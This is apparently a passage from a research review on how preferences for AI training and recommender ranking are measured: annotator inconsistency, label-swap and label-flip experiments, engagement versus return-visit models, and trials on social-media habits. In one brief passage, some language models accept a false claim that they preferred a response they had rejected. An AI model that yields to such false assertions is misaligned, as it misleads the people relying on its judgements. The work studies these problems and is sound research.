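The formula is exact for a single question, but it overestimates the ceiling when agreement is averaged over easy and hard questions. If p is 1 for half the questions and 0.6 for the rest, the true ceiling is 80%. Two sittings would agree 76% of the time, and from that the formula gives a ceiling of 86%.

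The derivation assumes that noise is independent between occasions. Memory breaks this assumption. An annotator who chose at random but recalls her choice will repeat it, and her perfect agreement with herself will give an estimated ceiling of 100%. The ceiling can also be too low. If she departs from her dominant answer mainly when she is tired, a model given the time of day could predict some of those departures and score above p without having any more information about what she values.

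The derivation also assumes that nobody really changes their mind. If answers contained no noise, but 32% of annotators switched to the other answer between one sitting and the next, consecutive sittings would again agree 68% of the time, yet a model that could predict the switches would score 100%. A third sitting helps to distinguish the two cases, because the first and third sittings would still agree 68% of the time with pure noise, but only 56% of the time with lasting changes at a steady rate. In the kidney study, the models fitted to different sessions agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12), which suggests some real change but not much within two weeks.

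In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a measured ceiling of this kind to judge simulated users. They went back to 530 people who had contributed to PRISM, a public dataset from 2023 in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the responses of 21 language models. Each returning participant talked to four models side by side, rated each conversation out of 100 and ranked the four models. The model with the highest rating also came first in the ranking in 68.8% of trials, and this figure was the ceiling. When GPT-4o played each participant and read that person's conversations, it picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time.

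This figure resembles the 68% above only by coincidence, since these participants had four options. It also compares answers to two questions from the same sitting. A perfect model could in principle exceed this rate of agreement, for the same reason that a model can predict an annotator's answer better than their previous answer does. Participants' behaviour agreed with their judgements much less. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched the favourite in their explicit answers in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% for guessing.

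### Answers from people who may have no opinion

Some annotators may have no dominant answer because they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same survey questions months apart, their answers on several political issues were only weakly related. Researchers call an answer given without an underlying opinion a non-attitude.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had judged very similar material. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. That figure probably exaggerates the inconsistency, because an annotator can give different scores to different responses without contradicting herself. Nearly all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses.

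For a stricter test, the researchers kept the 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. They sorted these by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The same polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
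| Mistake in using the scale or reading the text | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

These cases don't show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only those with scores at least 15 points apart, which excluded exact repeats with matching scores. The classification also depends on judgement. The coders considered five things, including whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the material, and they attributed all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and other routine exchanges to non-attitudes. A simpler explanation for some of them may be that PRISM participants often rated several responses together, so a plain "Hi there!" might score 100 beside a garbled reply and 50 beside a warmer one.

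Inconsistent annotators can also affect decisions about safety. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

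Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these inconsistencies are more than ordinary noise, which would average out over enough annotators. Averaging removes only errors with no consistent direction, but the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the rest. A more complex model of noise could allow for this bias, but they argue that it would still treat having no opinion as a weak opinion. The cause matters because a developer should discard answers that reflect no opinion but reword questions that people interpret in different ways. Ghafouri and colleagues also doubt that inattention is the main cause, because the inconsistencies remained among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and subject of the prompts.

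Their point about direction is good, but it doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is both perfectly consistent and as strict as the scale allows, so strictness and consistency may go together partly because of how the scale works. The 18.6% figure shows that verdicts depend on whose answers are included. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model, and they accept that some inconsistency is worth learning from. A person who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and a developer can reasonably train on that preference.

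### When annotators defend a choice they did not make

An annotator who does have a preference may still fail to notice when someone misreports it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the choice-blindness experiments with photographs to AI annotation. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and then explained some of their choices. Four times, the page asking for an explanation showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

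One participant chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". She picked the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. When the page showed her the other explanation, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, she praised it for being specific and accurate.

The explanations annotators wrote suggest that they do have real preferences. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation described the response the participant had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Only 21% of explanations drew on the swapped response. Most of the rest, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match with either. Many participants evidently remembered something about their choice and either didn't compare it with the page or didn't bother to object. Nine people who reported no swaps at the time described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

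Failing to notice a swap is a failure of memory or attention, or perhaps just politeness towards the person paying. It doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. To test that, Wu would have had to offer the same pairs again without swapping the answers, which the study did not do. A person can choose the same answer every time and still accept a false account of what she chose.

The result does matter for anyone who plans to check labels by asking annotators to confirm or explain them, because a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the annotator made the choice she is explaining. For the same reason, the confirmation window in the kidney study may have caught fewer mistakes than it seemed to. Asking annotators to choose again between both options, shown in a new order, would be a better check.

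The swaps came after participants had made their choices, so they did not produce wrong labels, and the 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are faulty. To study the effect of wrong labels, Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the results. Reversing 10% of labels reduced a small reward model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% reduced it by 4.5. But the average difference between the scores of better and worse responses shrank much faster. For the small model, it halved when about 16% of labels were reversed, and for a larger model, when about 33% were.

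The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain why accuracy held up. If annotators prefer response A to response B with probability q, and someone reverses a share s of the labels at random, the training data will show A winning with probability:

q′ = (1 − s)q + s(1 − q)

With q at 0.9 and s at 0.3, A wins 66% of the time instead of 90%. The difference between the two scores falls from 2.2 to about 0.7, but A still scores higher, so the model ranks the pair correctly. A developer who looks only at accuracy could therefore miss a large drop in label quality.

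Random errors are also the least harmful kind. Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left most of the learned signal intact, whereas reversing them on the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. This is a concern because people are least consistent about close pairs, as the kidney studies found. Real inconsistency should do less damage than Wu's reversals, though, because an unsure annotator will still pick the better response about half the time, while the experiment made every label in the selected group wrong.

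To see how much faulty labels affect an assistant's answers, Wu generated 64 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts and selected the one that each reward model scored highest. With half of the labels reversed, the selected responses were no better than random picks, although the reward model's own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew. The poor selection is expected, since labels carry no information about which response is better when a random half of them are reversed. The rising scores are the more useful warning, because a developer who relied on them would believe that the assistant was improving.

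Replacing annotators with language models does not clearly solve the problem. Wu calmly but falsely told fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always rejected the claim, but they could still see their original reasoning in the conversation. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52% of the false claims, up from 1.5%.

### Labels that depend on the question

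Repeating a question on the same screen also repeats any influence the screen has on the answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how much labels can depend on how they are collected.

The researchers taught people a simple driving game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared short stretches of driving. For example, one path might pick up a coin but lead away from the destination, while another passes no coins and heads straight for it. The path with the coin has earned more points so far, but the direct path reflects better driving. People could reasonably judge the paths by the points earned along them, which the researchers call partial return, or by the points lost compared with the best possible play, which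 they call regret.

In the largest experiment, with 124 people, some participants saw each path's partial return, some saw its regret and others saw neither. The choices of those who saw a number shifted significantly towards it, though nobody had told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate one of the two numbers had a similar effect, with ten people in each group.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices significantly towards partial return, but asking about decision-making had no significant effect on how closely choices followed regret. Each group had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In a version of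 the game that involved chance, one new question significantly moved choices towards a standard the researchers had not intended.

All the participants had learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers interpret the differences as changes in how people expressed their preferences, not in what they wanted the vehicle to achieve. They see this as an opportunity, because a well-designed question can make people's choices fit a developer's assumptions better. Asking two questions can also reveal more than asking one. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket was probably a bad decision. An AI system that learned only one of these facts would misunderstand the person.

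If an annotator prefers the same response when asked which is "better", which is "more helpful" and which she would rather receive, her preference probably doesn't depend on the wording. Her answers can also depend on what she thinks the labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed they were teaching an AI system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil a norm in it.

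### What people say they value and what they reward

General preferences may last longer than particular judgements. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning PRISM participants the descriptions they had written two years earlier of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This is an easier test than answering again, since people may be inclined to agree with their own words. Given the chance to edit their descriptions, 47% did, but most of the edits were small, even though the participants' use of AI had changed a great deal, with 5% using language models daily in 2023 and 32% in 2025.

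Lasting priorities are useful to a developer only if they help explain what people reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compares the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with the ratings they gave. Before talking to any model, participants rated the importance of seven qualities, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then rated 29,347 responses. Length, which the survey had not asked about, was the feature most strongly linked to high ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated about 5.6 points higher.

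Whether people's ratings matched their stated priorities depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used simple features of the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content. On average, people who cared more about a quality did not favour the matching text features any more than others did. The researchers then measured how strong other participants thought each model was on each quality. By this measure, people did give higher ratings to models that were strong on the qualities they cared about. When people's ratings don't match their stated priorities, the cause may therefore be a poor measure of the quality rather than people misdescribing themselves.

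Specific requests were more informative about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This resembles a successful later-choice test, in which earlier words predict later ratings. The result covers only some of the requests, because the automatic rules that searched participants' comments found about one in five.

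Stable differences between people were still hard to use. The researchers randomly split each person's conversations in half and used each half to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as length. Across people, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. When the researchers simulated people with stable tastes of a realistic size, the correlations were nearly as low, because half of a typical participant's record was only about three conversations. The low correlation among real participants could therefore come from too little data, even if their tastes were stable.

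A model trained on everyone's ratings correctly predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher 65.8% of the time. With such short records, the most useful personal information raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model without personal information raised it by 1.11. PRISM did not systematically ask people to rate the same responses twice, so nobody can say how close these figures are to the highest possible accuracy.

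Kirk and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from personalisation, but over a much longer period. They trained one language model on all the PRISM ratings from 2023 and another that also adapted to each participant. When the same people returned two years later and compared the models without knowing which was which, they preferred both to the original model. They rated the personalised model only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on everybody's ratings. Longer responses explain part of the preference for the trained models, though the personalised one kept an advantage over the original after the researchers controlled for length. Labels from a single session can therefore help predict choices two years later, but they seem to reflect mostly preferences that many people share.

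The reasons people gave for their choices were far more repeatable than the estimates of what they rewarded. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the reasons from one half of a person's conversations correlated with those from the other half at between 0.55 and 0.76. But adding those reasons to the prediction model did not improve its predictions of which response the person would prefer next.

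## Recommender systems: return visits and retention as signs of value

Recommender systems choose the posts, films or videos that each person sees. They learn from companies' records of every visit, and people who use a video app or a social network come back hundreds of times, whereas annotators usually judge a pair of answers once. Developers have to decide which of a person's many actions are the best evidence of what she values.

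### From clicks to return visits

Most recommender systems predict engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

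These reactions are plentiful, but many are impulsive. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. He may conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she would rather he moved it out of reach. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that training a system to predict behaviour makes this problem worse, because fast emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person. They are therefore easier to predict, and the system learns mostly from them.

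Coming back days later looks more like a considered choice than a click does. A person may click on a headline on Monday because it is in front of her, but by Thursday the headline has gone, and she can remember whether Monday evening was well spent. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Meta, is based on this intuition. Its model also allows for people returning on impulse, for instance when they pick up the phone to check for notifications. Companies also have a commercial reason to care about retention, since people who leave see no adverts and pay no subscriptions.

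### When longer sessions mean happier users

Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to know whether a company that cared only about its users' happiness could achieve it by maximising engagement. They treat each user as two decision-makers. An impulsive system reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective system looks ahead. They take the reflective system's preferences to be what the person actually wants. Four quantities describe the situation:

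- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system.
- W is the value of what she could be doing instead. The ratio v/W shows how the app compares with her alternatives.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item makes her continue automatically to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

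A visit then has four steps:

1. The reflective system decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time she will probably lose to impulse.
2. While she still wants more, each item brings her v and costs her W. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average.
3. Once she has had enough, further items bring her nothing and still cost her W each. The impulsive system keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average.
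4. She leaves at the first item that doesn't set off the impulsive system.

Adding up the two phases gives the expected length of a session and its expected net benefit:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)  
net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all. Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, and the company tries several versions of its feed:

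| Version of the feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Still more moreish | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more again | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third versions both lengthen sessions from 5 items to 8. One makes the user happier and the other reduces her benefit by more than half, but the company observes only the number of items. If the company keeps increasing moreishness, engagement rises until the visit is worth nothing to her, and then she quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the version with the most engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

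Moreishness isn't always harmful, because gripping items may also be better ones. Suppose v rises from 2 by the same amount as p, so that a feed with p at 0.5 has items worth 2.5. The user's net benefit then grows from 5 to about 6.5 as p rises to 0.55, and falls after that. Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. If a company replaces one good instructional video with a long series, q might rise to 0.9 while v falls to 1.4. Sessions double to 10 items, but the net benefit drops from 5 to 4, because the user now needs longer to get what she came for.

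### Checking engagement against surveys and visits

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell these cases apart. A company could ask people how long they had meant to stay, since in the moreish case the user wants 5 items but views 8. It could also suggest a break and see how many people leave right away.

Satisfaction surveys are another option, but a company would have to survey users of both the original feed and the moreish version. Within the moreish version, the formulas imply an average net benefit of about 1.0 for sessions of 2 items and 1.7 for sessions of 8. A company that surveyed only those users would find that longer sessions went with greater satisfaction and might be reassured, even though the average user had lost 60% of her benefit compared with the original feed.

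Visits can reveal the same problem without a survey. In the model, the user opens the app whenever the total value she expects from a session, averaged over the items she will view, is at least W. This average is 10/5 = 2 for the original feed, 16/8 = 2 for the more interesting one, and 10/8 = 1.25 for the moreish one. Suppose W changes from day to day and is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5, because on some days she has better things to do. She will open either of the first two feeds on 75% of days, but the moreish one on only 37.5%.

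A fall in visits can therefore reveal harm that session length hides, but the number of visits can also miss an improvement. On a day when W is 1, the more interesting feed raises her benefit from 5 to 8, yet she opens it no more often than the original, because a visit shows only that the app was better than her alternatives, not how much better.

The model also assumes that the reflective system always decides whether to open the app. This makes every visit a considered choice by definition, though that is what a tester would most want to check. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out habit formation, which they acknowledge may play a major role in overuse.

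### Inferring value from the timing of returns

Agarwal and colleagues drop the assumption that visits are always considered. They also object that the earlier model makes returning all or nothing, whereas real users come back more or less often. In their model, each session temporarily raises the rate at which the person returns, in two ways. The moreish part of the session has a strong effect that fades quickly, and the useful part has a weaker effect that lasts longer:

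visit rate = μ + Σ [a₁ b₁ e^(−b₁s) + a₂ b₂ e^(−b₂s)]

The sum covers all past sessions, and s is the time since each one. The base rate μ is how often she would visit regardless of past sessions. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are how many extra visits we expect a session's moreishness and usefulness to trigger, respectively, and b₁ and b₂ are how fast those effects fade. This model is a Hawkes process, which statisticians also use to study how earthquakes trigger aftershocks.

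Suppose that b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1, as in the researchers' simulations, with time in days. One session is mostly moreish (a₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 0.1) and another is mostly useful (a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 0.4). Each triggers half an extra visit on average, so a simple count of returns would not distinguish them, but their timing differs:

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after the moreish session | Extra visits per day after the useful session |
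|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the model, each item has a list of known features and each user has two unknown lists, one for what she finds moreish and one for what she finds useful. Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data on return times can identify both lists. A recommender can then rank items by estimated usefulness alone.

The proof requires the two effects to fade at different speeds and the sessions to be varied enough to cover every feature. The items a person sees must also not depend on when she visited before. This last condition is hard for a recommender system to meet, because such systems normally update their choices after each visit.

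Agarwal and colleagues mathematically separate a fast effect from a slow one, and they call the slow one utility because they further assume that people tire of empty content. Return times alone can't confirm that assumption. Suleymanov's method for analysing AI assistants had a similar gap, because it could recover two sets of preferences from an assistant's choices but couldn't show which set was the user's.

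The evidence for the method so far comes from data simulated from the model itself. Ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest benefit possible in the simulation, while ranking by engagement achieved about half of that, even when moreishness and usefulness conflicted only slightly. When the effects of moreishness and usefulness faded at the same speed, the estimates of what users found moreish and useful were very poor.

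The method also needs a lot of data. The experiment on fading speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but that loses some of the individual detail the method is meant to recover.

### What else brings people back

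Habit is the most serious difficulty for this approach. If a game that is hard to stop playing leads someone to open an app every morning for months, the effect fades slowly, so the model will count it as usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues state that they do not model long-term addiction, in which a person's visits may have little to do with her experience of the app. They expect return times to be, on average, a better guide than engagement, and cite earlier work that found a positive correlation between usefulness and long-term retention. That seems plausible for many services, but an average can hide errors for the heaviest users, for whom they may matter most.

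Notifications cause a similar error. Suppose an app sends a reminder two days after every session, and some people tap on it. These visits happen when the fast effect has faded, so the model will attribute them to lasting value from the earlier session. A company can remove this error by switching off reminders for a random group of users and estimating the model from their visits.

A lack of alternatives is easier to handle when it is constant. If a woman's choir announces its rehearsals on only one social network, she will keep visiting it however dull the feed is. The model attributes these steady visits to the base rate μ rather than to the content, whereas they would all count in the app's favour in a plain retention figure. Alternatives that come and go are harder to model. Someone stuck at home for a week with flu may open an app twenty times a day, and each visit will look as if the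 previous one triggered it.

People also open the same app for different purposes. Zang, Song and colleagues (2024) studied how to predict whether someone is opening an app to search or to browse for entertainment. If someone returns to look up a recipe, that suggests the search function works, but it is weak evidence that they valued the videos they watched last time.

Finally, a satisfying visit may be followed by a longer gap. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a past session can only increase the rate of return. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) instead models good recommendations as increasing visits and heavy use as depleting a person's interest. If a viewer stays away for a week after finishing a series she loved, her absence counts as a sign of little lasting value under the first model, but under the second it could mean that she had watched enough for a while. A tester would need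 to know why she stayed away, or at least whether she came back refreshed, to decide between these explanations.

### Adding ratings and alternatives

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use ratings instead of return times to separate value from impulse. They give each item an enrichment score u, for its inherent value to the user, and a temptation score v, for its immediate appeal. Both affect what she chooses and how she rates it afterwards, but in different proportions:

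choice score = c·u + (1 − c)·v  
rating score = f·u + (1 − f)·v

They assume that f is larger than c, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. If c is 0.3 and f is 0.8, a viewer's options on a free evening might look like this:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Science series | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
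| Action film | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

An engagement-based system would recommend the action film, and she would watch it, for an enrichment of 4. A system that recommended only the most enriching item, the documentary, would do worse, because she would scroll on the other app instead, for an enrichment of 1. The best recommendation is the science series by itself, because she would watch the action film instead if it were also listed.

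The best recommendation depends on what else she could be doing. Suppose she should be revising for an exam, and revising has an enrichment of 10 but a choice score of only 3.7. Everything on the platform would distract her from something better, so the system should recommend nothing, even though a company that judged it by return visits would count that evening as a failure.

Anwar and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed systems that ignored temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. MovieLens data can be used to test how well a method fits past ratings, but not whether viewers would be better off if a live service adopted it. The method also depends on the assumption about f and c. Its estimates would be wrong for a viewer who gives a worthy documentary five stars because she likes to think of herself as enjoying documentaries.

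Engagement can also be a poor measure of value when viewers face no temptation. Suppose a popular clip is worth 2 to every viewer, while a niche film is worth 20 to one viewer in ten and nothing to the others, who skip it. Each viewer visits ten times and sees one item per visit. A company that always shows the clip gets ten views per person, with a total value of 20. If it tries the niche film on the first visit and afterwards gives each viewer whichever item suits her, views fall to 9.1 per person, but the total value rises to 36.2. Views and value diverge even though every viewer always chooses what is best for her, because a view counts the same whether she values the item at 2 or at 20.

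Counting return visits would help here if fans of the niche film came back more often than other viewers. But nine in ten viewers saw nothing they liked on their first visit, and if enough of them never came back, the clip would score higher in a short retention test.

### What customers rented and what they watched first

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) compared people's plans with their later choices, using records from the Australian DVD-rental company Quickflix from March to June 2006. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted, had up to three discs at home at once and paid no late fees. The list recorded what they planned to watch, and the order in which they returned the discs indicated what they watched first. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals.

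The researchers asked 145 volunteers to rate a sample of films, to distinguish those that people feel they should watch from those that they simply want to watch. They then used features such as genre and age to estimate scores for all 17,258 films in the catalogue. A wartime documentary, *Kokoda Frontline*, was at the "should" extreme. The estimates imply that the same customer would keep it about a day and a half (17%) longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

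Customers also departed from their planned order. Among 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other, they returned the second film first in about 12% of cases. The rate was 13.3% when the first film was the more highbrow one and 11.3% when it was the less highbrow. Present bias predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small. If customers had reversed both kinds of pair at the lower rate, there would have been only about 120 fewer reversals out of 1,478. Most reversals must have had other causes, such as a change of mood or a guest's preference. The true effect may be larger, though, because some customers had already watched the first disc when the second arrived, so they couldn't reverse the order.

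Customers' tendency to keep highbrow films longer weakened as they gained experience. Milkman and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn about their present bias and curb it, since customers would have no reason to change if keeping the films longer had been the best policy. Customers may instead have learned which documentaries they would really watch and stopped ordering the rest. The first interpretation implies that the original list was the better guide to what they valued, while the second implies that the viewing order was better and that the list gradually came to match it.

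A customer's choices also depend on the alternatives available. Anwar and colleagues report that one of them rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched after four months, but eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight. There was always something easier to do at home and hardly anything else to do on the plane, so neither choice was close to unconstrained.

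### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

For social media, the most direct comparison of engagement with stated preferences is an audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had selected for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

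Overall, users preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological feed by only 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. A product team that relied on time spent would therefore have judged the algorithm a clear success, even though users reported almost no improvement.

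Milli and colleagues predicted that the tweets the algorithm selected would leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad. They reasoned that platforms use retention tests to choose between algorithms, and that people should return to things that make them feel good. Readers did report slightly more happiness (0.12 standard deviations), but anger rose by more than twice as much (0.27), and sadness and anxiety also increased. Retention tests may have helped shape the algorithm, but they did not prevent this rise in negative emotions.

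Stated preferences had drawbacks of their own. Re-ranking each person's tweets by their answers made the feed less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from their political opponents and tweets attacking their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People may sincerely want such a feed, but giving it to them does nothing to improve how political groups see each other.

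The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The re-ranked feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. The audit also collected ratings rather than later choices. Twitter let users switch to a chronological feed, but those who stayed with the algorithm may have only kept the default.

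### Reading a record of returns

A company can often use last month's visits to predict who will return next month. It is harder to tell whether a particular recommendation brought them back, because keen users see different things from casual ones. Suppose keen users return 80% of the time and casual users 40%, whatever they watch. If keen users account for three-quarters of documentary viewing and a quarter of action-film viewing, people will return 70% of the time after a documentary and 50% after an action film. A developer comparing these rates might conclude that documentaries raise the return rate by 20 points, even though they have no effect on it.

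Milkman and colleagues compared each person in their rental data only with herself, which removes stable differences of this kind but not the effects of changes in a person's life. During a quiet week, someone may watch more documentaries and open the app more often. Randomly assigning people to different recommendations deals with both problems, which is why companies test new algorithms that way.

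Records that leave out people who quit can also make a service look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the most engaged. In the worked example, the moreish feed halved the number of days the woman opened the app but made her sessions on those days 60% longer. An analyst who looked only at active users would report an improvement. The analyst could correct this by counting everyone who started with the service, including those who no longer visit, or by adding up total viewing, which averages 3 items a day with the moreish feed, down from 3.75 with the original.

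Even a randomised test that counts everyone measures what makes people return, and a well-timed reminder can do that without improving the service. Surveys can help distinguish return visits that reflect a better service from those that don't, but far fewer people answer a survey than leave a behavioural record. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using survey answers to find out where engagement is a reliable sign of value, rather than as the target itself. If changes that increase engagement with science videos also increase satisfaction, a developer can keep using engagement for those videos. If the same kind of change makes people less satisfied with celebrity gossip, neither more viewing of gossip nor more return visits by its viewers should count as success.

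## Randomised trials that follow users for weeks

A person who talks to a chatbot every evening for a month may end up wanting to talk to it more. A usage log can't show whether the chatbot caused this, because she may have started using it at a lonely time in her life. If researchers randomly assign who gets the chatbot, the two groups are alike on average at the start, so any systematic difference in their later choices comes from using it.

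Academic trials have measured how much participants used a product and enjoyed it, what they planned, and what they chose once the experiment had changed their routine. These measurements can show that exposure altered a later choice. It is harder to tell whether the new choice is a better guide to what people value, because people in both groups choose freely.

### After a break from social media

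In one of the best-known trials, published in 2020, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and compared them with users who kept theirs. Afterwards, those who had taken the break used Facebook less than the others and asked for less money to give it up again. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, report that the break also raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and that a later trial of five weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a similar index by about 0.05.

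The people who took the break may have discovered that they missed Facebook less than they had expected, or the break may have weakened a habit. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a trial designed to measure habit more directly. It defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using an app today makes a person want to use it more later, and a self-control problem, where she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance.

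The researchers analysed data from 1,933 American adults recruited in spring 2020 through adverts that did not mention phone use. Every five seconds, tracking software on each person's phone recorded which app was open, but not what the person was viewing in it. The researchers tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

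The researchers offered a random quarter of participants a bonus of $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. They announced the bonus three weeks before it began and kept recording use for six weeks after it ended.

| Three-week period | Reduction in daily use compared with people who had no bonus |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the bonus | 5 minutes |
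| During the bonus | 56 minutes |
| First three weeks afterwards | 19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes |

Participants foresaw most of this. They predicted that the bonus would cut their use by 52 minutes a day, and that part of the reduction would last. But they cut back by only 5 minutes beforehand, although starting early would have made the weeks covered by the bonus easier. That is 12% of what the researchers' model implies for someone who takes her habits fully into account. Evidently, people can know that today's use will affect what they want next month without taking this into account when they choose.

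Separately, the researchers let a random 60% of participants set a daily time limit for each app, to take effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 78% of this group still had binding ones in the last three weeks. Access to them cut use by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, whereas very few of the students who transcribed Greek letters for Augenblick and his colleagues would pay more than 25 cents to commit themselves.

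The limits would have removed 53 minutes a day from participants' earlier use. They removed less in practice, mainly because most people could postpone a limit when it arrived, and did. So the same person freely chose to stop at thirty minutes and then freely chose to carry on. Knowing which choice came later doesn't resolve the conflict, because someone who postpones a limit on Monday night may keep it in place for Tuesday. The willingness to pay is a reason to give the limit more weight, but it doesn't show that every postponement was a mistake, since some nights are exceptions.

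People's predictions of their future use were a poor guide to what they wanted. Participants with neither treatment underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only 6 minutes a day, or 4%. The survey had just reminded them of their recent average and offered a reward for accuracy. A person who wished she used her phone much less could therefore still predict her heavy use almost perfectly.

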